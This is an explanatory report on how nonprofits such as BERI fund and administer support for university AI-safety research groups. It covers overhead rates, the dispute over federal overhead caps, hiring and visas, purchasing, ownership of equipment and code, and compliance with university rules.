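| Route for $100,000 | Charge | Left for direct spending |
|---|---|---|
| Federal award to MIT | 62% of direct costs | $61,728 |
| Federal award to Berkeley | 60.5% of direct costs | $62,305 |
| Sponsor, Model A | 15% of the total | $85,000 |
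| Research gift to Berkeley | 10.5% of the total | $89,500 |
| Sponsor, Model C | 10% of the total | $90,000, less the receiving body's own costs |
| Foundation grant to a university | 10% of direct costs (assumed) | $90,909 |
| Other gift to Berkeley | 5% of the total | $95,000 |

Outside administration isn't necessarily cheaper than the university's. The two federal awards fare very badly in this table, but a donor who chose a Model A sponsor over a gift to Berkeley would lose $4,500. Donors save the most by avoiding the university when it would otherwise charge them the full federal rate, and many private donors can avoid that rate by making a gift.

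The formulas apply the indirect-cost rate to all direct costs, but universities apply it only to some and normally exempt expensive equipment. If E is the exempt spending, the formula becomes D = (T + rE) / (1 + r). With a $40,000 server in the budget, a $100,000 award at Berkeley's rate leaves $77,383 for direct spending, including the server. At MIT, for most awards that start after June 2026, the rate applies only to the first $50,000 of a payment to a partner institution.

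The timing of the charge also differs. A university charges overhead on an award as the group spends it, but Berkeley takes its levy on a research gift once, when it transfers the money to the department or center that will administer it. If money passes through two holders, both may charge for it. If a sponsor takes 10 percent of $100,000 and regrants the rest to Berkeley as an award at the full overhead rate, $56,075 is left for the work.

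Some of the charge may return to the group as administrative help. Of Berkeley's 10.5 percent, 7.5 percentage points go to the department or center that administers the gift, or $7,500 on a gift of $100,000. The department or center should spend that money on administering the gift, so a professor with a large research gift and slow paperwork could reasonably ask what help it is paying for.

BERI is hard to place in the table because it has offered its university services free, while donors have paid separately for its core staff. A funder comparing BERI with a university should include those donors' money in the cost.

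### Small grants earmarked for one group

Open Philanthropy has made small grants through BERI. In September 2024, it recommended $30,000 over three years for MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group, following an earlier grant that March. The work is fairly typical of university research and covers how people and AI systems interact in areas such as recommendation and policy. The public description doesn't list what the money would buy.

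The grant averages $10,000 a year. At the $35 to $50 an hour that BERI offered for the Princeton assistant, that would pay for about four to five and a half hours of help a week, before payroll taxes. This is much too little for a normal university post, but it would cover a lot of copy editing or subscriptions.

If MIT had received the $30,000 as a grant with overhead limited to 10 percent, the group would have had $27,273 for direct spending. At MIT's full on-campus rate it would have had $18,519, but that comparison is unrealistic because the funder could have set a low limit on overhead. Compared with a 10 percent limit, BERI would have saved the group at most about $900 a year, so lower overhead is a poor explanation for the arrangement. A more likely explanation is that MIT would have had to set up and report on an account for only $10,000 a year.

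Similarly, the $59,400 grant for the InterACT Laboratory at Berkeley would have left $53,163 after the levy if it had been made as a research gift to the university. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $35,000 for research activities at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The US federal rates don't apply to that grant, but a US funder may find it easier to pay a US charity than to make a small grant to a British university.

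An ordinary fiscal sponsor might turn such projects away. Educopia is looking for projects with at least $150,000 in annual revenue, fifteen times the Algorithmic Alignment Group's $10,000 a year. A sponsor has good reason to set a minimum, because a 15 percent fee on $10,000 is $1,500, which wouldn't pay for many hours of an accountant's time. Someone has to subsidize the administration of very small grants, and at BERI large donors have mostly done so.

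An earmark gives the group some security, since BERI can't move the money to another lab without the funder's agreement. By contrast, Open Philanthropy gave $70,000 to enlarge the 2024 cohort of BERI's university collaboration program, and BERI selected the groups. Professors in that cohort became eligible for help but had no set amount reserved for them. A general grant like this is better for the funder if BERI knows more than the funder about which groups need help, but worse for a group that wants to promise someone a two-year job.

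### The dispute over federal overhead

The figures above are still current so far, despite the US government's attempts to cut university overhead to 15 percent. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) announced a cap at that rate in February 2025, and the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Defense followed with their own. Universities and their allies sued, and the courts blocked all four.

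Ropes & Gray (2026), a law firm that represented some of the plaintiffs, explains the main ruling, which a federal appeals court issued on January 5, 2026. The court held that NIH couldn't impose the 15 percent rate on everyone, because Congress had barred NIH, in its funding law, from departing from the system of negotiated rates, and NIH's own regulations allowed exceptions only for a single award or a class of awards. The court did not decide that 15 percent was too low, so a future Congress could still choose that rate.

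The administration then let the deadline for a Supreme Court appeal pass and dropped its appeals over the other three caps, according to FABBS's *Trump Administration Forgoes Appeal in NIH F&A Rates Case* (2026). Thomas and Scarcella's *US must pay university group’s legal fees in case over Pentagon research* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a judge ordered the government to pay more than $450,000 of a university association's legal fees in the Defense Department case.

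Congress has also protected the negotiated rates by law. *FY 2026 and 2027 F&A Language* (2026), compiled by APLU, an association of public universities, lists provisions in the 2026 funding laws that stop NIH, NSF and the Departments of Energy and Defense from changing how they apply the rates. As of August, bills for 2027 that would repeat the protection for NSF and the Department of Energy had passed only a House committee.

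Universities have proposed replacing negotiated indirect cost rates with a new model, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Congress Pushes Back on Trump Indirect Cost Caps*. Universities would charge most costs of buildings, compliance and information services to each project as dollar amounts, and could add no more than 15 percent of the total award for general costs such as human resources and procurement. Congress has asked agencies to study the model without putting it into effect.

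The current dispute is over a broader rule that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed in May 2026. EDUCAUSE Review's *Understanding Proposed Changes to Federal Grantmaking Requirements* (2026) notes that the rule would not change how rates are negotiated but would tell agencies to prefer applicants with lower rates, other things being equal. In September, Congress barred OMB from finalizing the rule before December 11, 2026. AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule*, a campaign page by a biologists' association, urges Congress to extend that bar.

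NSF, the Education Department and other agencies have made similar proposals without waiting for OMB. *AAU and Others Warn Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) reported in November that more than 100 organizations had complained to Congress about these proposals. NSF has since removed the parts of its draft that rested only on OMB's proposal, according to AIBS.

None of this directly changes what a private donor pays. The caps applied to federal awards and would not have changed a foundation's limit, a university's gift levy or a sponsor's fee. A cap could still affect donors indirectly. UC uses its federal rate as the standard for private sponsors, so a lower federal rate might reduce what UC asks of a foundation. But a cap would also leave the university with a large budget shortfall. On a Berkeley project with $62,305 of direct costs, a 15 percent cap would cut the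 overhead from $37,695 to $9,346, and the university might well try to recover some of the difference from donors.

The proposed OMB rule could matter more to support nonprofits than the caps did. It would generally bar federal awards from paying publication costs without advance approval, require an agency's express permission for conference attendance, and add new limits on subscriptions and memberships. Groups already bring small expenses like these to BERI. The rule would also let agencies suspend an award for up to 90 days, which would give labs with federal funding a stronger reason to keep some private money in reserve, either in a gift account or with a nonprofit.

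### Whether outside-funded work free-rides on the university

A university administrator could fairly object that a group with an outside nonprofit gets the university's help without paying for it. An engineer on the nonprofit's payroll may use the university's office space, network and library, and work with students it recruited. The university's famous name may also help the engineer get replies to emails. If the engineer's salary and benefits cost $100,000, the university would receive $60,500 for its shared costs if the money came from an award at Berkeley's full rate, but nothing if it came through a nonprofit.

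The University of California holds that all sponsored agreements should share the cost of research. Overhead pays for buildings, administration, libraries, and the offices that review research on human subjects. UC also considers its federal overhead rate too low to cover the full cost. If many groups moved their spending to outside charities, the remaining groups would have to pay more or the university would have to make cuts.

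The university's actual loss is smaller than $60,500, however. Berkeley already accepts research gifts with a levy of 10.5 percent, so a donor would have to give $111,732 to leave $100,000 for the engineer, and the university would keep $11,732. If the donor would otherwise have made that gift, the university loses $11,732 when the money goes through a nonprofit instead. If the university could not have hired the engineer in time, it may lose nothing, since the donor might not have given the money at all.

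The nonprofit also does some of the work that overhead pays for, such as running the payroll, signing contracts and keeping the accounts, but it doesn't supply the building. MIT's overhead rate for most federal research is 62 percent on campus but only 5.9 percent off campus. Accounting rules affect both figures, but the gap suggests that most of the charge is for being on campus. On that basis, the objection is weak for a remote copy editor and fairly strong for a full-time engineer with a desk on campus.

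Reputation is harder to deal with because the overhead rate doesn't cover it. A lab that uses its university's name to raise private money is using something valuable, but the university also gains if the research is good. An administrator can reasonably ask for disclosure of the outside support and a say in how outside staff use the name. UC policy also requires grants and contracts for university work to go through the university, so an investigator shouldn't assume that sending the money elsewhere is purely a private choice.

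A group can answer most of the objection by paying for what it uses. It could ask the department to set a charge for a desk and network access, or ask the donor to give to the university as well as the nonprofit. Using the nonprofit mainly for things the university can't do in time would also help. The administrator has good reason to complain if a lab makes routine, on-campus hires through the nonprofit just to avoid a 10.5 percent levy.

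## Hiring people and buying things through the nonprofit

Once a nonprofit holds a group's money, its staff use it to pay an assistant or provide a working server. They can do this quickly only for a group they already know. A professor new to BERI can't expect it to hire an assistant in two days, because BERI has to accept the group first.

### How a group becomes a collaborator

BERI has recruited university groups through application rounds. It announced one on April 29, 2021, and closed it on June 20, then announced another on July 14, 2023, with a deadline of August 31. Groups had about seven weeks to apply in each round, and BERI then had to choose among them. That is longer than the roughly four weeks before a manager at the University of California's head office reads an ordinary job application, though a group only has to join once.

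In 2022, BERI invited applications from university-affiliated groups and individuals with "longtermist" projects, meaning those intended to improve the long-term future. In 2023, it sought academics whose research fit its mission and called the successful applicants trial collaborators. A trial is sensible for both sides because BERI can see what a group asks for and the professor can see how fast BERI answers.

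BERI's free help with purchases might mean that its staff place the orders and the group pays, or that BERI also pays the bill up to some limit. A lab that needs a $40,000 server should ask which before it applies.

### Who can ask, and who answers

People other than professors also make requests. In January 2022, BERI surveyed 58 people from its 14 university collaborations. It had helped 47 of them during 2021, an average of more than three per collaboration. One respondent lost eligibility after leaving an organization that BERI supported and had to move operations to another provider. Researchers who may change jobs may want to find out early what would happen to their ongoing projects.

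If several people can make requests, the principal investigator should set written limits on what each person can request. For example, any member might request purchases of up to $200 and the lab manager up to $2,000, while only the investigator could request a new position. Without limits, a doctoral student could commit the group to a year-long contract it doesn't need.

Few people at BERI answer these requests. Elizabeth Cooper, then the deputy director, wrote in an October 2024 post for BERI that everyone outside the core staff worked in the groups BERI supported and had no part in running BERI. She spent 35 percent of her time directly helping university groups. In two weeks she logged 80 tasks, which took from one minute to two and a half hours each.

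In January 2024, BERI had two full-time core staff for 37 university groups. If both spent 35 percent of a 40-hour week on direct support, each group got an average of about 45 minutes a week. That is enough time to handle a subscription and a couple of reimbursements, but a hiring round would take many weeks' worth of a group's share.

### The Princeton assistant, step by step

BERI published the hours, pay and term of one such job, at Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory. Fernández Fisac studies how robots can learn new skills and share space with people without causing accidents, and how AI systems can avoid harming people in conversation. His lab wanted help with research operations, publications and outreach, so BERI asked for some background in robotics or AI and the ability to work independently.

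The lab and BERI also have to agree on a budget. Ten hours a week for 26 weeks is 260 hours. The table adds the employer's share of Social Security and Medicare taxes, assuming the assistant is an employee, and an assumed 20 hours of BERI's staff time for the hiring round and payroll. The staff time is priced at the middle of the salary range BERI advertised for its next deputy director.

| Cost of the first six months | At $35 an hour | At $50 an hour |
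|---|---|---|
| Wages for 260 hours | $9,100 | $13,000 |
| Employer's payroll tax, 7.65% | $696 | $995 |
| 20 hours of BERI staff time (assumed) | $1,250 | $1,250 |
| Total | $11,046 | $15,245 |

If BERI doesn't charge the lab for its staff time, the lab has to raise only the first two amounts. On these assumptions, the staff time is 8 to 11 percent of the total, somewhat less than the 15 percent the sponsor Educopia charges. A difficult search could easily push the share above 15 percent.

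BERI then advertised the job with rolling applications, so the lab could choose someone as soon as a good candidate applied. Hiring this way can still be slow, because finding a person who knows robotics and wants ten hours of administrative work a week may take longer than completing any university's paperwork. BERI's core staff run hiring rounds, but someone from the lab has to judge whether a candidate understands the research.

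Once an assistant is chosen, BERI agrees on terms with them, collects the tax forms and, for an employee in the United States, checks their right to work there. The assistant then reports hours for each pay period. Someone in the lab should confirm the hours before BERI pays, since BERI's staff cannot see whether a remote assistant in another organization did the work.

Extending the job by another six months would cost the same wages again. The professor should probably start looking for that money by the third month, because funders can take months to decide and the assistant needs time to find other work if the funders refuse. If the job ends, BERI makes the final payment and the lab has to recover its files, passwords and equipment.

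### The same job at a university

Princeton University also hires directly for this kind of work. It advertised a full-time specialist position in the Adel Research Group, another robotics group on campus, to help with lab management, grants, public relations and research. The one-year position paid $70,000 to $80,000, and renewal depended on performance and continued funding.

For a 40-hour week, that salary is about $34 to $38 an hour, but a full-time university employee also gets benefits. Villanova University charges grants 25.38 percent of full-time salaries for benefits. At that rate, the specialist would cost $42 to $48 an hour, which is close to the $38 to $54 for BERI's assistant including payroll tax. The robotics lab saves money mainly because it can buy ten hours a week instead of forty.

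A university can also create part-time jobs, but the process has more steps. At Villanova, the grants office approves the budget for anyone new on a grant, and the university may have to create and advertise a position. Princeton University's job advertisement *Research Assistant* (2025) gives a requisition number for a temporary post in a behavioral science lab, so at least some short-term jobs at Princeton go through the formal hiring system.

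At Berkeley, though, 260 hours is far below the 900-hour limit for a job that a supervisor can fill without advertising. Even a full year at ten hours a week would be under the limit. A Berkeley professor with a competent administrator and a candidate in mind might not need BERI for a job like this.

### Employee or contractor

An employer withholds tax from an employee's pay and contributes to Social Security and Medicare, while a contractor pays their own taxes. The parties can't choose freely between the two, and calling someone a contractor in the contract doesn't make them one.

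For federal taxes, a worker is an employee if the hirer has the right to control how the work is done, as well as the result. No single fact decides this, so the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considers whether the hirer gives instructions or training, whether the worker can make a profit or loss and serve other clients, and how permanent the relationship is.

California has a stricter test, which it extended to most work in a 2019 law known as AB 5. A worker there is an employee unless the hirer can prove all of the following:

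- **A.** The worker is free from the hirer's control and direction.
- **B.** The work is outside the usual course of the hirer's business.
- **C.** The worker has an independent trade or business of the same kind.

Part B is awkward for a support nonprofit. A plumber's work is clearly outside a bakery's usual business, but a machine-learning engineer's work may not be outside the nonprofit's. The nonprofit could argue that its own business is administration, but that argument is weak for BERI, which has advertised hiring experts for research support as one of its services. California applies an older, looser test to some occupations, including many freelance editors and graphic designers who meet further conditions. BERI lists contractor classification, "especially California AB 5", among the subjects its next deputy director will have to learn.

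A copy editor who takes a fixed fee for one report and has a dozen other clients is probably a contractor under either test. The Princeton assistant looks much more like an employee, because the job has regular hours, hourly pay, an expected extension and a professor who sets the tasks. Working remotely and independently slightly favors contractor status, but not enough to rely on. The applicable state law generally depends on where the assistant works, so BERI may not know which test applies until the lab has chosen someone.

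Whether the assistant is an employee or a contractor also affects their take-home pay. On $13,000 of pay, an employee's own share of Social Security and Medicare taxes is about $995. A contractor owes about $1,837 in self-employment tax and gets no unemployment insurance from the job.

Universities often apply fixed rules to avoid misclassifying employees as contractors. Kent State University's *Staffing the Funded Project* requires the university to pay as an employee anyone it has employed within the last year. This is stricter than the general federal test, which has no fixed waiting period. A nonprofit that never employed the person isn't bound by Kent State's rule, but it still has to apply the federal test. A research assistant who leaves the university on Friday and starts the same work for the same professor on Monday doesn't become a contractor just because the nonprofit is now paying.

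The nonprofit may be able to pay a genuine contractor sooner than a university would. Under Boston University's *Research Related Payments*, the university negotiates and signs a contract, the department creates a purchase request, and the consultant can invoice after receiving a purchase order. The university then pays 30 days after the invoice date. A small charity can pay on the day it approves an invoice if it has the cash. A contractor who wants prompt payment should have the payment date written into the contract.

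### Who supervises embedded staff

One organization legally employs embedded staff while another supervises their daily work. For example, the job of operations assistant at CHAI was advertised on BERI's website, but CHAI expected the assistant to work with CHAI's assistant director, partly in a Berkeley building.

The university group normally sets the tasks, but the nonprofit has to handle pay, leave, discipline and dismissal. If the professor tells an assistant not to come back, the nonprofit must end the employment lawfully. The university may also be responsible, because US labor law can treat two organizations as joint employers when both control the work.

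Handling complaints is the hardest part of this arrangement. BERI has a code of conduct for all its employees and contractors, and it tells anyone harassed by a BERI representative to contact its executive director or, anonymously, a professional mediator who isn't an employee. An embedded assistant can therefore complain to someone outside the research group. But a professor at Princeton isn't a BERI representative, so an assistant complaining about one may also need to use the university's process. The agreement between the nonprofit and the group should name a person at each institution who will take such complaints.

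### Benefits and job security

Part-time workers often get few benefits wherever they work. Villanova charges 7.75 percent of part-time salaries for benefits, barely more than the 7.65 percent payroll tax. Federal law requires employers to offer health insurance only to employees who average at least 30 hours a week, and only if the employer has 50 or more full-time employees or the equivalent. Moving the Princeton assistant to a university payroll might therefore add little beyond library access.

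A full-time engineer has more to lose. In November 2021, BERI advertised a software engineering job at the University of Massachusetts Amherst that was funded for at least one year, with any extension dependent on raising more money. The specialist at Princeton also had a one-year job that depended on continued funding, so being employed by a university doesn't make a grant-funded job permanent. But a university usually offers a bigger pension and health plan, and it has other labs that might hire someone whose grant runs out. An engineer comparing two offers would need to know the cash value of the nonprofit's benefits and its notice period.

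### Paying people in other countries

Someone who works from home in Canada for a California lab doesn't need a US visa, but the nonprofit still has to follow Canadian employment and tax law. *Engage contingent workers*, a guide for managers at the research software company Digital Science, warns that local authorities may decide that a contractor abroad is really an employee. They may also decide that the contractor's activities give the company a taxable presence in the country, for example if the contractor regularly works from a home office that the company pays for.

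The second problem is probably smaller for a charity with no profits to tax, though a US charity isn't automatically exempt from tax in other countries. Anyone who pays a full-time "contractor" abroad for years risks having that person reclassified as an employee.

One solution is an employer of record, a company that legally employs the person in their own country and charges the nonprofit for wages, local taxes and a fee. At BERI, dealing with these companies is part of the deputy director's job. They make more sense for full-time staff than for small jobs. A fee of $500 a month, for example, would add $3,000, or 23 to 33 percent, to six months of the Princeton assistant's wages.

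Hiring a contractor to spend three weeks building a website is simpler. The nonprofit needs a written contract, the right US tax form and a way to send the money. The contract should state the currency, who pays the bank charges, and what happens if a transfer fails.

### Visas

The H-1B is the usual US visa for skilled foreign employees. Congress limits most employers to a total of 85,000 new visas a year, and they enter a lottery in the spring for jobs that start in October. Universities, nonprofit research organizations, and nonprofits affiliated with a university are exempt from the limit and can apply at any time.

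Under the federal regulations, a charity is a university's affiliate only if it is part of the university, is under shared control with it, or has a formal written affiliation agreement with it for research or education. If the charity relies on an agreement, contributing directly to the university's research or teaching must also be one of its fundamental activities. Helping university researchers is not enough by itself, and an agreement to buy supplies for one lab is unlikely to be enough.

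A charity that isn't exempt can still hire some people outside the visa limit. They must spend at least half of their working time on duties at the university that directly advance its research or teaching. Since January 2025, remote work within the United States can count. A full-time engineer embedded in a Berkeley lab fits this rule well, but someone who runs the charity's own accounts and contracts probably doesn't. BERI doesn't offer visa sponsorship for its deputy director post.

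Employers exempt from the annual H-1B limit are not exempt from the fee that President Trump introduced by proclamation in September 2025. An employer must pay $100,000 with a new H-1B petition for a worker who is outside the country. Universities must pay it too, unless the government grants a rare exception in the national interest. The immigration authorities later explained that the fee doesn't apply when someone already in the United States successfully changes to H-1B status or extends it. A lab could therefore avoid the fee when hiring a recent Berkeley graduate on a student visa, but not when hiring an engineer living in Toronto.

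The fee is nearly eight times the highest wages for the Princeton assistant's first six months, so it would rule out most jobs of that size. The proclamation was due to expire in September 2026 unless the president extended it, and opponents challenged it in court. An employer should ask an immigration lawyer whether it is still in force before making an offer.

A professor can accidentally break visa rules by having the nonprofit pay a foreign student or postdoc. A foreign doctoral student can usually work on campus for the university, but a job with an outside charity generally counts as off-campus work and needs separate authorization. An H-1B postdoc at the university can't take a second job with the nonprofit unless the nonprofit files its own petition. Calling either of them a contractor doesn't remove these requirements. It is usually easier for the university to pay them.

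### What embedded staff do

BERI began by helping CHAI with its website and events. In January 2019, Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine-learning engineers for CHAI, temporarily or permanently. Open Philanthropy's staff had talked to professors and students and concluded that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help. Unlike event staff, engineers can change the research itself, for instance by making possible an experiment that a doctoral student couldn't program alone.

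The job at Massachusetts was to write a software library that companies and researchers could use for Seldonian algorithms, which let a user specify unsafe or unfair behavior and limit the probability that a trained system will show it. When a forum reader asked how useful this would be for AI safety, BERI replied that it wasn't aware of any public discussion and pointed to the paper and to the judgment of the Long-Term Future Fund, which had paid for the project. It is reasonable for BERI to rely on the funder's judgment, but this means that its willingness to hire for a project is not an independent review of the project's merits.

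Some roles are closer to research than to support. The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley works on AI standards, which are shared rules and methods for managing the risks of AI systems. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative AI Risk Management Frameworks* (2024) describes a $713,000 grant to BERI to develop such methods and analyze standards. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity AI Risk Management Frameworks* (2024) describes a $200,000 grant to the center for related work. BERI thus received 78 percent of the money. Most of it probably pays for people, since standards work needs little equipment.

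These researchers write guidance that AI developers can apply. CITRIS's *Policy Lab helps craft new standards on AI risks, ethics* describes one example, an updated guide to managing the risks of general-purpose AI systems. Eight people wrote the guide, including Nada Madkour and others at the cybersecurity center.

You can't tell from job titles who employs the people in such a team. Tech Policy Press's *Nada Madkour* lists Madkour as a non-resident research fellow and senior standards researcher at the center's AI Security Initiative. A more recent *Nada Madkour*, by Madkour herself, gives her title as the initiative's director. A fellow or even a director may be on the university's payroll, a nonprofit's, or neither. An administrator who needs to know which organization is responsible for someone should ask to see the employment contract.

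Outside staff may also need a formal status at the university. Berkeley Lab, for example, lets a host request affiliate status for subcontractors and consultants, who then receive a badge and may get access to computer systems. The group should request this status before the person's first day so that the nonprofit doesn't pay an engineer who is still waiting for computer access.

### Approving and paying for purchases

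A purchase through a nonprofit needs two approvals. Someone in the research group decides that the group needs the item, and the nonprofit's staff check that the group has the money, that the donor's terms allow the purchase, and that it serves a charitable purpose. BERI's core staff buy things, approve card payments and manage a budget for each project.

This should take minutes for a $30 monthly software subscription. The group should set up the account with a shared email address so that it doesn't lose access when one person leaves. It should also review its subscriptions once or twice a year. Five forgotten subscriptions at $30 a month cost $1,800 a year, which is more than the Princeton assistant earns in a month at the lower rate.

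Travel requires more evidence. The nonprofit can book a flight itself or repay the traveler, who normally has to supply receipts and explain the purpose of the trip within about 60 days. Otherwise, the tax authorities may treat the repayment as income. If the nonprofit offers an Uber account, as BERI does, visiting speakers don't have to pay for rides and claim the money back. The account can be used for work trips, such as a ride from the airport to a workshop, but not for personal ones.

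Events are riskier because the nonprofit usually signs the contract with the venue. If a professor cancels a $20,000 workshop and the venue keeps half, the nonprofit owes $10,000 even if the group's budget has run out. Staff should therefore set aside the full cost before signing. They should check whether the group needs insurance, and who is responsible if the event is on campus.

### What the nonprofit must refuse

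Besides the charity-law limits on gifts, insiders and lobbying, employment and tax law rule out some requests that may sound harmless. The nonprofit can't hire someone in the United States who has no right to work there, and it can't pay an obvious employee as a contractor, even if the professor prefers the simpler arrangement. It also can't pay a person or organization under US sanctions without a license, a restriction that could easily come up for a charity that pays people in many countries.

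The nonprofit should also refuse to pay people for hours the university already pays for. It might pay a full-time postdoc for separate weekend work if the university allows outside jobs and the postdoc's visa permits it.

A good nonprofit will also question requests that look odd, even if they are legal. BERI wants a deputy director who will "question, verify, and push back" when something seems wrong. A professor may find this irritating when ordering a keyboard. But if an email in the professor's name asks for an urgent $15,000 transfer to a new bank account, calling the professor to check could prevent the group from losing its budget for the year to fraud.

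### Who owns the equipment

The nonprofit owns what it buys with its own money until it gives the item to someone else. The professor doesn't become the owner by choosing a laptop or keeping it at home. The nonprofit can either donate a server to the university or keep it and lend it to the lab.

If the nonprofit donates a server, the university becomes responsible for insuring and disposing of it, and university technicians may be more willing to maintain it. But the server may have to stay if the professor leaves. If the nonprofit lends the server instead, it can let the professor take it to another university, but the nonprofit has to track and insure the machine and get the university's permission to plug it in. A written agreement should settle these terms before delivery, along with who pays for electricity and repairs.

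BERI's largest purchase of this kind was probably for CHAI. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,126,160 to BERI to help create an in-house computing cluster for CHAI, buy computing resources, and hire a part-time system administrator. The administrator was important because a cluster soon stops being useful without maintenance. CHAI would use the machines, but the grant's purpose leaves it unclear whether BERI or the university would own them.

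Renting computing power avoids the question of who owns the equipment, but it needs a spending limit. Suppose a lab rents eight graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI experiments, at $1.50 an hour each. If a student forgets to turn them off over a three-day weekend, the lab loses $864. The nonprofit should set an automatic cap or alert on the account, since its staff won't otherwise notice the charge until the bill arrives.

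### A nonprofit that supplies the computers itself

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, instead runs its own cluster and lets researchers use it free. According to CAIS's *Compute Cluster*, the cluster had 256 A100 GPUs in September 2025 and a dedicated team to help users. At $1.50 per GPU per hour, renting that many GPUs for a year would cost about $3.4 million.

A lab with access to the cluster doesn't have to buy or insure its own GPUs, and many labs can share one team of technicians. Sharing also reduces waste, because one lab can use the GPUs while another writes up its results. CAIS lists dozens of papers that the cluster supported, on topics like getting around chatbots' safety training and detecting when a language model is lying.

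The disadvantage is that CAIS decides who can use the cluster. As of September 2025, it was accepting new outside users only if they had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organization. The A100 also dates from 2020 and is much slower than newer chips, so the cluster is better suited to studying small and medium-sized models than to training models near the frontier.

BERI can buy whatever a group needs if there is money for it, while CAIS offers free computing power, which is expensive to rent. Some researchers have used both. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose MIT group has had grants through BERI, co-authored two of the papers that CAIS lists. His group's latest grant provides $10,000 a year, enough to rent eight GPUs for about five weeks at $1.50 an hour each.

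## Following university rules and keeping the university's trust

A professor who gets an engineer through a nonprofit is still a university employee, and the engineer's work in the lab is usually still part of university research. Some hiring and purchasing rules no longer apply because the university does not employ the engineer or make the purchases, but the rules about conflicts of interest, human subjects, data and campus access still do.

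BERI has offered groups help that would be "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". Before asking BERI to buy software, a group should know whether the university is just slow to buy it or has prohibited it. Buying it through BERI harms nobody if the university would take three weeks to do the same. But if the university's security office has rejected the software, a professor who has BERI buy it and then installs it on a lab computer is breaking the university's rule.

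### Outside roles and financial interests

Universities ask about outside roles because these can take up a professor's time or give the professor a personal stake in university decisions. Professors at the University of California (UC) report their outside professional work every year and need advance approval for some of it, such as taking an executive post or administering a grant at an outside foundation. Those on nine-month appointments can spend up to 39 days of the academic year on outside work, or about a day a week.

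Professors have an outside job to report if they join BERI's board, but not if they only ask BERI to pay a copy editor. When BERI began, Critch ran it while also working at CHAI, its main client. In its first proposal to Open Philanthropy, BERI (2017) explained that he was unpaid, vetted every request it took on and wanted to spend at most one day a week running it. UC's limit for professors may not have applied to him, but a department would reasonably want to know about such a role, and could then ask somebody else to approve the charity's spending on the center.

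Researchers with funding from the National Institutes of Health must also tell their university about most outside income above $5,000 that relates to their work. They must report related travel that a charity pays for, even if the charity books and pays for it directly. A professor could easily miss this, since the same trip is exempt if another university pays.

Universities often learn about an unreported role from public documents. A US charity's tax return lists its directors and their pay, and researchers tend to thank their supporters in their papers.

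### Support to list in federal grant applications

Researchers who apply for federal research money in the US must by law list all resources available for their research, from American or foreign sources, whether or not the resources pass through the university or have a cash value. Equipment and employees count if they directly support the research and take up some of the researcher's time.

The National Science Foundation (NSF) asks about in-kind support (goods or services rather than money) worth at least $5,000. Six months of the Princeton assistant's wages are well above that, and supervising an assistant takes time, so a professor in that position should expect to list the help. A $30 monthly subscription is far below the threshold. If the assistant will work on the project in the application, the professor instead describes the help in the section on facilities and other resources.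 Gifts are exempt if the giver expects nothing in return, but the professor should let the university's grants office decide whether an assistant counts as a gift.

Applicants certify that their list is complete. An agency can reject an incomplete application or end an award, and the government can sue. In 2023, Stanford paid $1.9 million to settle allegations that it had failed to disclose foreign support for 12 of its faculty. Applicants must disclose domestic support too, but enforcement has concentrated on foreign money, so a professor who forgets to list support from a domestic charity is probably at less risk.

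A program officer could easily find the omission, because Open Philanthropy's public grant pages name the labs that its grants to BERI were for. Some universities publish such support themselves. Teesside University, in England, has an entry in its public research register titled *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative collaboration fund*, for a project on existential risks of AI that ran from January to December 2021. A Berkeley lab could publish the same information on its website with little effort.

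### Inventions and code

An inventor in the United States owns an invention until they sign it over to someone, even if the government paid for the research. The Supreme Court confirmed this in 2011 in a case between Stanford and the drug company Roche. A Stanford researcher had promised the university to assign his inventions to it. He then visited a company to learn a laboratory technique and signed a form that immediately assigned his resulting inventions to the company. The form prevailed over his earlier promise, so Roche, which had bought that part of the company's business, could keep using the invention.

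A nonprofit's engineer who works in a university lab can also end up promising the same invention to two organizations. UC requires people who use its research facilities to sign its patent agreement even if it doesn't employ them, and this conflicts with the nonprofit's employment contract if that contract claims everything the engineer invents. The nonprofit should therefore exclude work for the lab from its claim, or agree with the university in advance on who will own what.

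An employer normally owns the copyright in code its employees write as part of their job, while a contractor owns the copyright in their code until they assign it in writing. If a BERI employee, a contractor and a doctoral student each write part of a program, it could have three or four owners, including the university. This may not matter while everyone is working together, but a company that wants to license the program will ask for proof of ownership, and the contractor may be hard to find by then. For a lab that intends to publish its code, the simplest solution is to choose an open-source license at the start and require every contributor to accept it.

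### Human subjects, data and campus access

Suppose an embedded assistant plans to recruit 500 people online to test whether a chatbot can change their political opinions. The professor designed the study and will publish it, so the university's ethics board needs to review it before the assistant recruits anyone, even if a nonprofit pays the participants. The professor should name the assistant in the application, and the assistant may have to take the university's training and sign an agreement to follow its rules.

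Dividing a study between institutions can leave a gap in ethics review. In 2014, researchers at Facebook and Cornell published an experiment that had altered what almost 700,000 Facebook users saw, to test whether this affected their emotions. Cornell had decided that its ethics board didn't need to review the study because Facebook had run the experiment and Cornell's researchers had seen only the results. After a public outcry, the journal published a statement of concern about whether the participants had consented. A lab with embedded staff would have a weaker excuse than Cornell, since the professor directs their work. People typically discover that approval is missing when a participant complains or a journal asks for the approval number, and an ethics board generally can't approve a study after the fact.

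If an AI company lends a lab an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement with the university, the agreement may allow only university employees to use it, so the professor should check before giving the nonprofit's engineer a password. UC also has standard security terms for outside suppliers that handle its data, and it can make a department pay for a breach if the department ignored the security policy. Sharing a student's login with the engineer is itself a breach, and because access logs show which account copied a file, the student could be blamed for a breach the engineer caused.

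An embedded worker's badge and computer account should have an end date. The nonprofit must tell the lab promptly when someone leaves, because the university won't see the departure in its own payroll. Comparing the nonprofit's staff list with the lab's active accounts every quarter would find most mistakes.

### Using the university's name

Embedded staff often have good reason to mention the university, since they work with its researchers every day, but they shouldn't suggest that it employs them. An engineer could write "employed by BERI, working with the Safe Robotics Laboratory at Princeton" in an email signature. California law makes it a misdemeanor to use the University of California's name without permission in a way that implies its endorsement.

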